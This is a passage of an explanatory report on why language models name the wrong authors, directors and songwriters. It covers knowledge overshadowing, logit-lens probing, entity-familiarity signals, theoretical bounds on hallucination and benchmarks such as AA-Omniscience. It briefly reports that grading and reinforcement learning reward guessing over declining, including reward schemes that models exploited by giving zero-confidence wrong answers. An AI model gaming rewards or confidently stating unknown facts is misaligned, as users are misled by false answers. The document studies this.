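Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) give a later example in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote the paper *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, and it named Kaplan instead of Yi Tay. Kaplan wrote a much better-known paper on scaling laws, and those words in the title influenced the model's answer more than the rest of the title did.

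### How the error rate rises with the imbalance

Examples can't show that an imbalance in the training text causes these errors, so Zhang and colleagues trained models on data in which they controlled it. They built pairs of fact sets whose sentences share most of their words. In each pair, m sentences lead to a common answer and n sentences, which differ in one part, lead to a rare answer. Two ratios describe the pair:

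- *Relative popularity*, P = m / n, is how many times more often the common answer appears.
- *Relative length*, L, is the length of the whole question divided by the length of the part that tells the two cases apart. The researchers count seven tokens in "A famous singer in North Korea is". If "singer" is the distinguishing token, L is 7.

L therefore measures how small a share of the question the crucial detail takes up, rather than how long the competing fact is.

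The error measure is

R = p(common answer | rare question) / p(common answer | common question)

If a model gives the common answer to 90% of the common questions and 45% of the rare ones, R is 50%.

For the 2025 study, Zhang and colleagues trained models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on sequences of random tokens. The sequences had no meaning, so the models couldn't infer an answer from anything else, and the training data contained no false statements. P ranged from 2:1 to 100:1 and L from 1:1 to 100:1, with the other ratio held at 5:1. In both cases R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the ratio:

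R(P) = α log(P / P₀)

R(L) = β log(L / L₀)

Here α, β, P₀ and L₀ are constants fitted to the results. Going from 5:1 to 10:1 thus adds as much to the error rate as going from 50:1 to 100:1. This pattern ends when the rate reaches its ceiling.

The table gives R as a percentage in the 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, who further trained existing models on similar data. The "event" rows use invented facts, written in plain English, about where events happened. A comparable set in the 2025 study placed five unrelated events in Dubai and one in Istanbul, to see whether a model would put the Istanbul event in Dubai too.

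| Data and model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens, Pythia 160M | 46.6 | 74.2 | 92.6 | 95.8 |
| Random tokens, Pythia 2.8B | 63.4 | 85.1 | 87.0 | 92.7 |
| Random tokens, Llama 2 7B | 78.5 | 86.2 | 96.3 | 100.0 |
| Events, Pythia 410M | 30.4 | 33.6 | 42.6 | 60.0 |
| Events, Llama 2 7B | 51.2 | 59.4 | 67.8 | 74.4 |

The models had trained on both the rare and the common facts, yet at a ratio of 100:1 they mostly gave the common answer for both. This may be because learning the detail that distinguishes them reduces the training loss very little at that ratio. A model that ignores the detail and gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the data has an average loss of 0.64 per answer at 2:1 but only 0.056 at 100:1, and learning the detail can reduce the loss by no more than that.

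The experiments show that a model can give a wrong answer even when its training data contained no false statements. The experiments' percentages are not estimates for songs or films, because a real question contains many clues and a real songwriter credit isn't a string of random tokens.

The evidence on question length is thinner for large models. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o how likely a dead cat in Schrödinger's box was to be alive when someone opened the box. It correctly answered 0% when the question was short. When a longer version listed the dead cat among other contents of the box, it answered 50%, as in the original thought experiment, where the cat starts out alive. One example is weak evidence, but it suggests keeping a question short when the answer depends on one detail, such as a release year.

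The researchers also conclude that larger models suffer more from overshadowing, but their figures support this only weakly. In the Pythia family, the average rate on random tokens was 77.3% for the smallest model and 82.1% for the largest, but at a ratio of 100:1 the smallest did worse than the largest. In Li's test, larger models answered more factual questions correctly. Both results could be true, because every model in the overshadowing experiments had trained on the rare facts, whereas in ordinary training a larger model also learns facts that a smaller one misses.

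### Testing whether a detail had any effect

Overshadowing suggests a remedy, which the 2025 study calls CoDA. It compares the probabilities for the full question with those for the same question without the overshadowed detail. In its simplest form, each candidate gets the score

log p(name | full question) − log p(name | question without the detail)

Suppose a model gives Palahniuk a probability of 0.6 and Woods 0.2 when the question includes the year 1996. Without the year, it gives Palahniuk 0.9 and Woods 0.02. Palahniuk's score is ln(0.6 / 0.9) = −0.41 and Woods's is ln(0.2 / 0.02) = 2.30. Woods has the higher score because including the year raised his probability tenfold, even though Palahniuk was more probable both times.

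This method raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B from 41.4% to 65.0% on a test about the timing of invented events, but it did only about as well as normal decoding on ordinary trivia. Either overshadowing causes few errors on such trivia, or the method fails to correct them.

A tester can use the same idea on any chatbot by asking the question with and without the detail. If a model names Neil Young as the writer of "Old Man" whether or not the question mentions *Forever Changes*, the album title had too little effect to change the answer. If it switches to Arthur Lee when the album is mentioned, the title changed the answer, but the model named the best-known member of the right band.

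### When the right name is there but scores too low

The overshadowing studies compare questions with answers, while Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue: Why LLMs Hallucinate Answers They Can Decode*, examined the computation in between. (Sok and colleagues gave a different study the same main title.) They tested eight open models, with one to eight billion parameters, on 500 PopQA questions each. A model failed a question if its top choice among tokens containing a letter or digit was not the first token of the right answer. The models failed on 72% to 85% of the questions.

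#### Reading the name mid-computation

A model normally computes its token scores after the last layer. A method called the *logit lens* applies that step to the internal state after an earlier layer, which shows what the model would have answered if it had stopped there.

Ruscio and Thompson compared the right answer's first token with up to eight decoys in the layers between 40% and 90% of the way through the network. The decoys came from the answers to other questions of the same type, such as other directors' names when the question asked for a director. They called a failure *readable* if the right token's best score in those layers was higher than every decoy's best score.

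Between 23% and 42% of failures were readable, depending on the model. Because the logit lens can be misleading in the middle layers, a separate program was also trained to pick the right token from the internal state. It succeeded in 27% to 31% of failures. An identical program trained on random labels succeeded in 10% to 15%, about the rate expected from guessing among nine tokens. So the internal state contained evidence for the right name in a substantial minority of failures. It is harder to say which ones, since the logit lens, the trained program and a third method all agreed on only 10% to 16%.

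Some of these cases may not be real errors. When two films share a title, a model may have learned who directed each and could give the director that PopQA doesn't list.

#### The selection margin

To find out why another token came first, Ruscio and Thompson measured the *selection margin*:

M = z(a) − z(b)

Here z(a) is the final logit of the right answer's first token, and z(b) is that of its strongest rival. If M is negative, the rival has the higher logit.

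They then split each logit into two parts. The *baseline* is the score that a token gets from the model's average internal state over all 500 questions. The *item-specific part* is whatever the particular question adds or takes away. The margin splits in the same way:

M = [baseline(a) − baseline(b)] + [specific(a) − specific(b)]

With invented numbers for *Choke*, the split might look like this:

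| | "Stuart" (right) | "Chuck" (wrong) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.0 | 5.0 | −2.0 |
| Item-specific part | 11.2 | 10.0 | +1.2 |
| Final logit | 14.2 | 15.0 | −0.8 |

The question shifts the odds towards "Stuart", but not by enough to overcome the baseline, which favours "Chuck". With a margin of −0.8, "Chuck" is e^0.8, or about 2.2, times as probable as "Stuart" at temperature 1.

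In the real data, the baseline favoured the wrong token in 67% to 82% of failures. Its average contribution to the margin was between −1.1 and −2.0, enough on its own to make the wrong token about three to eight times as probable. Tokens that are common in ordinary text tended to have higher baselines (correlation 0.50 to 0.57). This depends on how common the token is rather than how famous the person is, so "John" counts as common even when it begins the name of an obscure songwriter.

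But frequency alone doesn't explain the errors. When Ruscio and Thompson removed the direction associated with token frequency from the final state, the right token ranked first in only 2% to 5% of failures, compared with 0.5% to 2% when they removed a random direction.

#### A repair that mostly fixed only the first token

A token's logit is a fixed number for that token multiplied by its *support*, which is how far the model's final internal state points in the token's direction. For each failure, Ruscio and Thompson raised the right token's support to the median level in the model's own correct answers. This put the right token first in 83% to 92% of failures, while a random change of the same size did so in less than 1%. Setting the rival token's support to its usual level in correct answers put the right token first in only 3% to 8% of failures. Most failures therefore had too little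 support for the right name, rather than unusually strong support for the wrong one.

The repair is useful only as an experiment, because it requires knowing the right answer. It also doesn't show that the model had stored the fact. Raising almost any token's score high enough would presumably make the model choose it, and the repair worked no better on readable failures than on the others.

After the repair, nearly all answers started correctly, but the models went on to give a correct full answer in only 31% to 38% of failures. A model made to write "Stuart" still has to produce "Woods", and it may continue with some other Stuart. About a third of failures therefore look like failures of recall, since the model could complete the name once it had the start. The true share may be lower, because the first token of a name is a large hint.

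In a further experiment, Ruscio and Thompson did not use the answer key to find the right name. For each model, they found 18 to 45 questions that it answered correctly in one format but wrongly in another, such as with "Q:" instead of "Question:". They copied the internal state from the successful run into the failing one, about three quarters of the way through the network. The first token of the right answer then ranked first in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the copied state came from a different question. Even a trivial change in format can thus determine how much support the model gives the right name.

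The repair worked less well on some newer models. In the Qwen3 family, it put the right token first in 47% of failures for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 85% for the 14-billion-parameter model, but the rate did not rise steadily with size in between. All these results combine PopQA's 16 kinds of fact, so the figures for directors and authors alone could differ.

A processing error distorted the scores in an earlier version of the paper, which concluded that the repair hardly ever worked on Qwen2.5 3B and that models fall into two groups. In the corrected version, the repair puts the right token first in 91% of that model's failures, and Ruscio and Thompson have withdrawn the two-group claim.

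### Why a familiar name makes a model answer

A model that doesn't know a credit could still decline to answer, but whether it does depends partly on how familiar the title is. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models for details of 10,895 films and 8,448 songs, along with basketball players and cities. The film details included the director, screenwriter and cast. The song details included the artist and album but not the songwriter. The researchers counted a film or song as known if the model got at least two details right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the cases in between.

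They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many patterns, only a few of which are active at once. Some patterns were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones, and the same patterns worked for all four kinds of entity. The Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" activated a known-name pattern, while "Turquoise Submarine", which doesn't exist, activated an unknown-name pattern.

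The signals affect whether the model answers. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name signal in the two-billion-parameter model, it declined almost every question about unknown entities. Strengthening the known-name signal made it decline slightly less often. In one example, the model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, an invented basketball player, but made up an answer when the known-name signal was stronger. The unknown-name signal also reduced later layers' attention to the name, which made it harder for them to extract facts about it.

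The changes were about twice the normal size of the internal state, so they show what the signals can do rather than how much they matter in everyday use. The effects were also weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. A separate study, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, found similar signals in languages other than English. In Arabic, Gemma 2 2B confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and changing the signals still affected that wrong answer, so a known-name signal doesn't mean that the model has the right fact.

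Something similar seems to happen in a larger commercial system, Claude 3.5 Haiku, where Anthropic found a circuit in which a familiar name overrides the model's default of declining to answer. When asked for a paper by a particular author, the model gave a wrong answer, apparently because the familiar name had switched off the default even though the model couldn't name one of the author's papers. This supports the findings from Gemma, but it comes from a few prompts on which the researchers' method worked, and they report that the method often fails to give a satisfactory explanation.

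Songwriter credits seem especially prone to this error because so many pages about a song leave out its writer. The title can be familiar enough that the model answers even though its training data rarely links the song to its writer, and the singer's name is the obvious wrong answer.

If this is right, models that don't have the answer should guess more readily about famous works than obscure ones. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* draws a similar conclusion about well-known and obscure people. Head-to-Tail allows a rough check. Of the film questions GPT-4 did not get right, it answered 36% wrongly in the most popular group and 16% in the least popular, and declined the rest. For books, the figures were 32% and 14%. Llama 2 did not show this pattern. Its figures for films were 46% and 50%, so familiarity may matter only in models that have learned to decline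 obscure questions.

Asking a small model whether it knows a work is an unreliable check. When Ferrando and colleagues asked "Are you sure you know" followed by a name, the smaller Gemma model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities.

### Sorting the errors in a test log

None of the studies of model internals examined the errors about *Choke* or *Trucker*, and a tester usually can't look inside a commercial model. The wrong names still provide clues, but sorting the names requires a catalogue of each person's other credits, such as IMDb or MusicBrainz.

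A wrong name can fit several categories, so the tester should go down the table and use the first one that applies. "Same genre or era" comes late because it is broad. Two directors of American comedies from the 1980s will match whether or not the model confused them. To estimate how many matches are coincidence, the tester can shuffle the wrong names among the questions and sort them again. If 40% of the wrong names match the right person's genre and decade before shuffling and 35% do afterwards, chance would produce most of the matches.

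The category describes the error but does not prove its cause. Apart from *Choke*, the examples below are illustrations rather than recorded answers.

| Type of error | Example | How to recognise it | What to try next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same title | Chuck Palahniuk for *Choke* by Stuart Woods | The person made another work with the same or nearly the same title | Ask with and without the year. If the answer stays the same, look the work up. |
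| Performer given as writer | Whitney Houston for "I Will Always Love You", which Dolly Parton wrote | The person recorded the song but has no writing credit | Ask for the writer and the performer in the same question |
| Frequent collaborator | Tim Burton for *The Nightmare Before Christmas*, which Henry Selick directed | The person has another role on the work or often worked with its maker | Name the role exactly, then ask who held the other roles |
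| Same genre or era | Sergio Leone for *Django*, which Sergio Corbucci directed | The only link is the genre, period or country | Repeat the question. If the names vary, the model is probably guessing. |
| Invented name | "Bryan McLearden" for Bryan MacLean | No catalogue lists anyone with that name | Rule out a misspelling or pseudonym, then test whether the model can pick the right name from a list |

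## How training decides whether a model guesses or declines

Two models that have learned roughly the same number of facts can differ greatly in how often they name the wrong songwriter. Kalai and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, first with only the question and then with an instruction never to decline. The figures are percentages of all questions.

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
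|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, bare question | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| o4-mini, told to answer | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, bare question | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to answer | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

Pretraining makes a model more likely to guess, and post-training can either correct this tendency or make it worse. When the two models had to answer, they did about equally well. When given only the question, GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of the questions it would have got wrong. This lowered its share of correct answers by about 6 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 56.

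### Why a model that imitates text states false credits

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model that imitates its training text well must state some false facts, even if the text contains no errors. The proof uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how often new text will state a fact that the training text doesn't contain. Removing a random statement from the training text leaves the rest without that fact only when the fact appeared once. The share of statements whose fact appears only once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next statement will contain a new fact.

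Suppose the training text has a million statements naming a film's director. Of these, 100,000 are about films that appear only once, and the other 900,000 are about 50,000 better-known films. About 10% of new statements would then give a credit that the training text lacks. A model that imitates the text has to assign about 10% of its probability to such credits, but it has no basis for separating the true ones from the false ones. If every film has one real director and 50,000 plausible wrong ones, nearly all of that 10% goes to false credits.

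In its simplest form, the theorem is

share of false statements ≥ M − K − 300 × (T / F) − 7 / √n

Here M is the share of statements whose fact appears once, K is the model's miscalibration, T / F is the ratio of true to false statements, and n is the number of statements in the training text. The inequality holds for at least 99% of possible training texts. For a perfectly calibrated model in the film example, it gives

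0.10 − 0 − 300 / 50,000 − 7 / 1,000 = 0.087

so at least 8.7% of the director credits that the model writes are false.

That version covers text that a model writes without a prompt. In 2025, OpenAI extended it to questions and to replies of "I don't know" by comparing writing an answer with judging one. Suppose a test contains half true credits and half random false ones, and a credit counts as accepted if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model will reject the true credits it has never seen, which make up 10% of the true half, or 5% of the test. OpenAI proved that, apart from small correction terms, the error rate when answering is at least twice the error rate when judging, so the minimum error rate when answering is again about 10%.

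The version for questions needs much more text before it guarantees any errors. Its sampling term is (35 + 6 ln n) / √n, where n is the number of statements. For a million statements, the term is 11.8%, which is more than the 10% it is subtracted from. With 100 million statements in the same proportions, the term falls to 1.5% and the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8.5%.

In OpenAI's example, if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of them wrong. But the formal definition counts statements, not people or films. In the film example above, two thirds of the films appear only once in the text, yet they account for just 10% of the statements. The theorem's 10% therefore applies to questions asked in proportion to how often the text mentions each film. A tester who picks films at random from a catalogue should expect a much higher error rate, although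 the theorem doesn't give a figure for it.

### Which credits fit the assumptions

A model is "calibrated" in this theorem if it produces statements about as often as real text does, which is different from stating its confidence as an accurate percentage. A model that declines every question about obscure films is badly calibrated in this sense, because the text it learned from names their directors, but any confidence percentages it states may still be accurate. The theorem therefore doesn't make errors inevitable in a finished assistant. OpenAI gives the example of a program that answers from a question-and-answer database and a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Santosh Vempala, a co-author of the OpenAI paper, said in a talk that post-training could in principle cut the error rate to zero.

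The theorem also assumes that the training text contains only true statements, at most one per document, each drawn independently. False statements in the text should raise the error rate further. Independence is less realistic for film credits, because websites copy them from one another and developers then remove many of the duplicates. Kalai and Vempala also assume that nobody could work out an unseen fact from the rest of the text and that no unseen fact is very common. *Innovation* (2026) notes that without such an assumption, one form of the bound becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough. A model can sometimes guess the director of an unseen sequel from the earlier films, so the arbitrary-facts assumption doesn't fully hold for credits either.

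The theorem does not explain models' errors about books well. Publishers and authors want people to hear about a book, so its author's name usually appears many times in training data, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get such facts wrong. Yet models often invent references to books and articles. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

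The theorem may well explain errors about facts that appear on only one web page, such as who wrote a particular self-published novel or B-side. It doesn't explain GPT-4's mistake about *Choke*, because many pages must name Stuart Woods as the author. For most songs, films and books that people ask about, errors more likely happen because the model picks a better-known name or fails to recall the right one.

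### A test on film facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theorem on IMDb records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They trained simple models on 10,000 records, varied how often each record was repeated, and had each model generate 10,000 new records. As the share of facts that appeared once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to 50%. The theorem allows the second share to be lower than the first because it subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

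The experiment used bigram models, which choose each item by looking only at the one before it. Such a model picks a film's year from the genre alone, so it easily combines parts of different films. The experiment confirms the direction of the relationship but doesn't give an error rate for a modern chatbot.

Miao and Kearns then trained four small transformers, the type of network that chatbots use, on invented biographies. The models again made fewer false statements when fewer facts appeared only once in the training data. The researchers also repeated a random 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training. In T5-Small, this cut false statements by about 40% when 28% of the facts appeared only once.

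The method looks less promising for chatbots. The two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's assistants, made more false statements after late repetition and only 8% to 10% fewer after early repetition. The 40% figure also comes from text that the model wrote freely. A model can improve on that measure by writing about the repeated people more often, which doesn't help a user who asks about somebody else. On direct questions, T5-Small's error rate barely changed after the repetition, whereas it kept falling slowly under ordinary training.

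Kalai and Vempala reviewed the study for the journal that published it, so it isn't a fully independent check of their theorem.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

In the other half of its 2025 argument, OpenAI explains why models still guess after post-training. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average. Declining earns zero, so guessing is always at least as good.

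Most of the tests that developers compete on reward guessing over declining. OpenAI examined ten influential ones, including the science test GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, grades replies from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an honest "I don't know" may get a 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing factual errors may get a 5 or 6. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) found the same incentive in four older tests. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, for example, random guessing earns 25% and declining earns nothing.

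Researchers have long had tests that penalise wrong answers, but Kalai and colleagues argue that a few such tests can't outweigh the many that reward guessing. They propose instead stating the scoring rule in existing questions, so that a model is told, for instance, that declining earns 75% of a point. A single model could then do well whether the rule favours guessing or caution.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* objects that changing a test's scoring affects training directly only if developers also train on that test. Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring has a wider, indirect effect, because developers use test scores to choose data, designs and training methods. This is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can easily measure how much a leaderboard influenced a particular model.

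Another weakness, which Kalai and colleagues concede, is that users seldom say how harmful a wrong answer would be. Someone who asks a chatbot who wrote a song just types the question, so a model that declines sensibly only when the prompt states a penalty for wrong answers would still guess.

A stated confidence threshold has little effect on how often small open models decline. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of models with three to eight billion parameters on general trivia and PopQA. With the threshold at 75%, the models declined 20% of questions on average. Adding one line that told them to reply with only the answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% slightly reduced the share they declined, by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

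When Moon made these models answer every question, they were right about 35% to 61% of the time. They declined 91% of questions when allowed to, so they must have withheld most of the correct answers they could have given. They also failed when Moon gave them a candidate answer and its probability of being right, so that they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. They scored 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

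The four larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did better, declining more often as the threshold rose, though still too rarely. Stating the scoring rule may therefore be useful for testing and training, but adding it to a prompt won't make a small model decline specifically when its answer is likely to be wrong.

### Fine-tuning on new facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues gave an early warning about post-training in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). According to OpenAI's summary, fine-tuning a model on facts that were new to it reduced errors at first and increased them later.

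Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 10,000 questions about the directors of silent films, and the model learned only half of the answers in pretraining. The training rewards the model for recalling the answers it has stored and, on the other questions, for producing a name without any stored fact to support it. The model may pick up this habit and carry it over to questions about other films. The decline followed by a rise would make sense if a model first learns to answer from what it has stored and only later memorises the unfamiliar examples.

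A company that wants a chatbot to answer questions about its film catalogue should therefore be wary of fine-tuning the model on the catalogue. If it does, it can first ask the model each question several times and leave the ones the model can't answer out of the training data.

### Training a model to decline

The developer can instead keep those questions and change the target answer to "I don't know". Moon lists several studies from 2024 in which fine-tuning taught models to decline questions beyond their knowledge. The labels have to match what the particular model has stored, because a larger model trained on a small model's labels will learn to answer "I don't know" about credits that it has stored.

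It is harder to train a model to decline more or less often depending on the stakes. Moon trained a version of OLMo 3 7B to make the right decision at two thresholds. It didn't respond consistently to thresholds that weren't used in training, and it stopped declining when Moon added one line to the prompt. Training at four thresholds worked better. The model answered fewer questions when the threshold was higher, but its decisions still didn't match the rule closely enough to pass a test Moon had set in advance.

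Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, can teach a model to decline every question if the penalty for wrong answers is too large. Earlier work reviewed by Moon found that a single model responded only weakly to a penalty stated in its prompt, while separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better.

A simpler option is to leave the decision to a program outside the model. The program takes the probability the model assigns to its answer being right, adjusts it using questions with known answers, and withholds the answer if the result is below a threshold. In Moon's tests, this did better than the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 50%. But when Moon based the adjustment on general trivia and applied it to PopQA, it did worse than that line at 75%. A music app's developer should therefore set the threshold using questions about songs.

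In the models that Moon tested, preference training raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by 9 percentage points compared with training on example responses alone.

### What training for reasoning does to errors

Developers train reasoning models largely with reinforcement learning. The model writes out its thinking, a program checks the final answer, and training strengthens whatever led to a right one. If a wrong answer earns zero and so does declining, this training favors guessing, as right-or-wrong tests do, but it changes the model's weights directly.

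*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared ways of rewarding models that state their confidence. In one comparison, rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy from 9% to 17%, but average stated confidence rose from about 60% to about 98% and no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

Under two schemes that rewarded only accurate confidence, accuracy fell to zero and stated confidence fell almost to zero. A wrong answer given with 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and it is much easier to produce than a right one. Eight other schemes reached accuracies of 17% to 22%, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of no more than 16 points. The choice of reward can therefore determine whether reinforcement learning produces an overconfident model.

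The harm may spread beyond the subject of the training. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* cites work by Yin in which errors in using software tools increased after reinforcement learning on school maths problems.

Early reasoning models made more factual errors in some tests. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini reports results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. The older reasoning model o1 gave false answers to 16% of the questions, o3 to 33% and o4-mini to 48%. But o3 also answered more questions correctly, 59% against o1's 47%. It seems to have answered many questions that o1 would have declined, getting some right and more wrong.

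Later results show that a reasoning model can decline often, and they don't support a general rule that reasoning models err more. GPT-5-mini, also a reasoning model, gave about a quarter as many wrong answers on SimpleQA as o4-mini did. Li's comparison of models with thinking on and off found that thinking made some of them decline more. These comparisons involve finished products that differ in many ways, so they can't isolate the effect of reasoning training.

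### What declining costs in correct answers

Kalai and colleagues also measured the downside of making four leading models more cautious. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the system declined to answer. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores and rounded.

| Model | Correct, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Declined, before → after |
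|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 1 → 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 → 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 4 → 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33 → 46 |

The method removed between two and four wrong answers for every correct answer it withheld. For Gemini 3 Pro, this trade is worthwhile if the harm of a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a right one.

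Between 9% and 20% of the answers were still wrong. Many of these must be errors that a model repeats, so asking twice can't detect them.

The method would lower all four models' scores on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers, and Grok 4 would lose 13 points. This is good evidence for the incentive argument, since a developer who adopted the method would make its product more reliable but lower its leaderboard score. When the questions included the scoring rule, the method improved the score at every penalty. With no penalty, the system never declined and used the second answer to pick the better of the two.

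### Rising accuracy on SimpleQA Verified

Scores have kept rising. When Google announced Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it reported 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, compared with 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These scores don't measure how often the models gave a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues' run on the original SimpleQA suggests that Gemini 3 Pro still declined almost no questions, so it gave a wrong answer to nearly every question it didn't get right. Google had improved the model's recall much more than its willingness to decline.

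### What AA-Omniscience measures

Jackson and colleagues designed AA-Omniscience to test whether models guess or decline when they don't know an answer. It encourages them to decline, and its questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

In October 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the results for the new version, shown here as of 1 November 2026. The table also includes some earlier models' results on the original questions. Several columns are calculated from the published scores, and all except net score are percentages.

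| Model | Version | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | Original, 2025 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81 | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original, 2025 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49 | +5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Original, 2025 | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26 | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Original, 2026 | 65 | 22 | 13 | 63 | +43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69 | +46 |
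| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11 | +54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model, but when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 69% of the time. Gemini 4 Carbon got about 9 points fewer right and 17 points fewer wrong, which gave it the best net score. Gemini 4 Carbon would clearly be the better choice for a printed concert programme, but a quiz team would do better with Fable 5.1.

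Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. It wasn't among the top three on net score, so it can't have answered much more than 48% of the questions correctly. It must have declined about half of the questions or given only partly correct answers to them.

### Why size predicts accuracy better than the hallucination rate

Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models were clearly more accurate but didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. Accuracy depends heavily on how many facts a model has stored, while the hallucination rate depends largely on how post-training has taught the model to handle questions it can't answer.

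In an extreme case from August 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard for the original questions. With only about one billion parameters, it can't have stored many expert facts about law or medicine, so it must have declined nearly everything it didn't know. OpenAI says more generally that avoiding false answers doesn't require a larger model.

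The formula also puts accurate models at a disadvantage. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Fable 5 both answered about 22% of the original questions wrongly, but their hallucination rates were 26% and 63%. Haiku failed to give a correct answer to 84% of the questions and Fable 5 to only 35%, so about the same number of wrong answers made up a much larger share of Fable 5's failures. If a company enlarges a model and it learns to correctly answer questions it used to decline, its hallucination rate rises even if it makes no more mistakes.

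A larger model may also have more trouble telling which questions to decline. A small model that has learned almost nothing about contract law can decline every question on it, while a large model that has learned a lot about it has to separate the case names it has stored from others that only look familiar.

### How far the results apply to songs, films and books

AA-Omniscience is designed to avoid trivia. One question asks which county contained a farm at issue in a 1963 case before the Arkansas Supreme Court, and another asks for a software version number. Artificial Analysis used GPT-5 to write and filter the questions and kept the set difficult for leading models. The wrong-answer rates of 22% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 5% for Gemini 4 Carbon are therefore not estimates of how often these models would name the wrong film director.

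The ranking of models could easily be different for music too, since the best model varied by field in the 2025 results. Claude 4.1 Opus did best in law, software engineering and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics.

A model's tendency to decline probably carries over from AA-Omniscience to songs better than its accuracy does, because the tendency comes partly from training that covers many subjects. A model that declines 37% of hard expert questions is likely to decline some questions about obscure B-sides too. But a familiar title can make a model answer even when it doesn't know the song's credits, and popular songs have far more familiar titles than court cases do. Ordinary users also don't tell a chatbot that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Both differences suggest models will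 guess more often about songs than on AA-Omniscience.

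## Published tests on films, music and books, and what access to a database changes

Few published tests cover creative works, and the newest mostly don't test whether models know who made a work. A large film test from 2026 has models name actors, two music tests mainly cover artists' lives and careers, and a book test has models recognise a passage of text. PopQA and Head-to-Tail still come closer to testing knowledge of credits. The newer tests are better evidence of how much access to a database helps a model, and of which mistakes remain.

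### Gracenote's test of 2,600 films and shows

In March 2026 Gracenote, owned by the ratings company Nielsen, listed 100 top films and 100 top television shows in each of 13 countries. PPC Land reports that Gracenote compiled the lists with Gemini 3.1 Pro, then gave the same instructions to two copies of Claude Sonnet 4. One copy had to answer from its training data alone, while the other could query Gracenote's database. Gracenote compared their answers on the title, description, actors, genres, release year and running time, but not the director.

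The copy without the database got every measured detail wrong for 506 of the 2,600 titles, or 19.5%, according to Gracenote. For the top 100 US films, the lead actors it named matched the database 53% of the time. Actor matches ranged from 34% in the Netherlands to 71% in South Korea, and genre matches from 73% to 86%. Genre is easier to guess, and a model that confuses one thriller with another still gets the genre right.

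Gracenote sells the database connection that the study recommends. This is a good reason to look closely at how it arrived at its counts, though they may still be right.

Gracenote marked the answers against its own records. The copy of Claude with database access drew on the same records, so Gracenote would have marked an answer correct even if it repeated an error in them. The comparison therefore can't measure how much the database improves accuracy. Some mismatches may also be harmless, for instance if Claude listed a film's second-billed star first.

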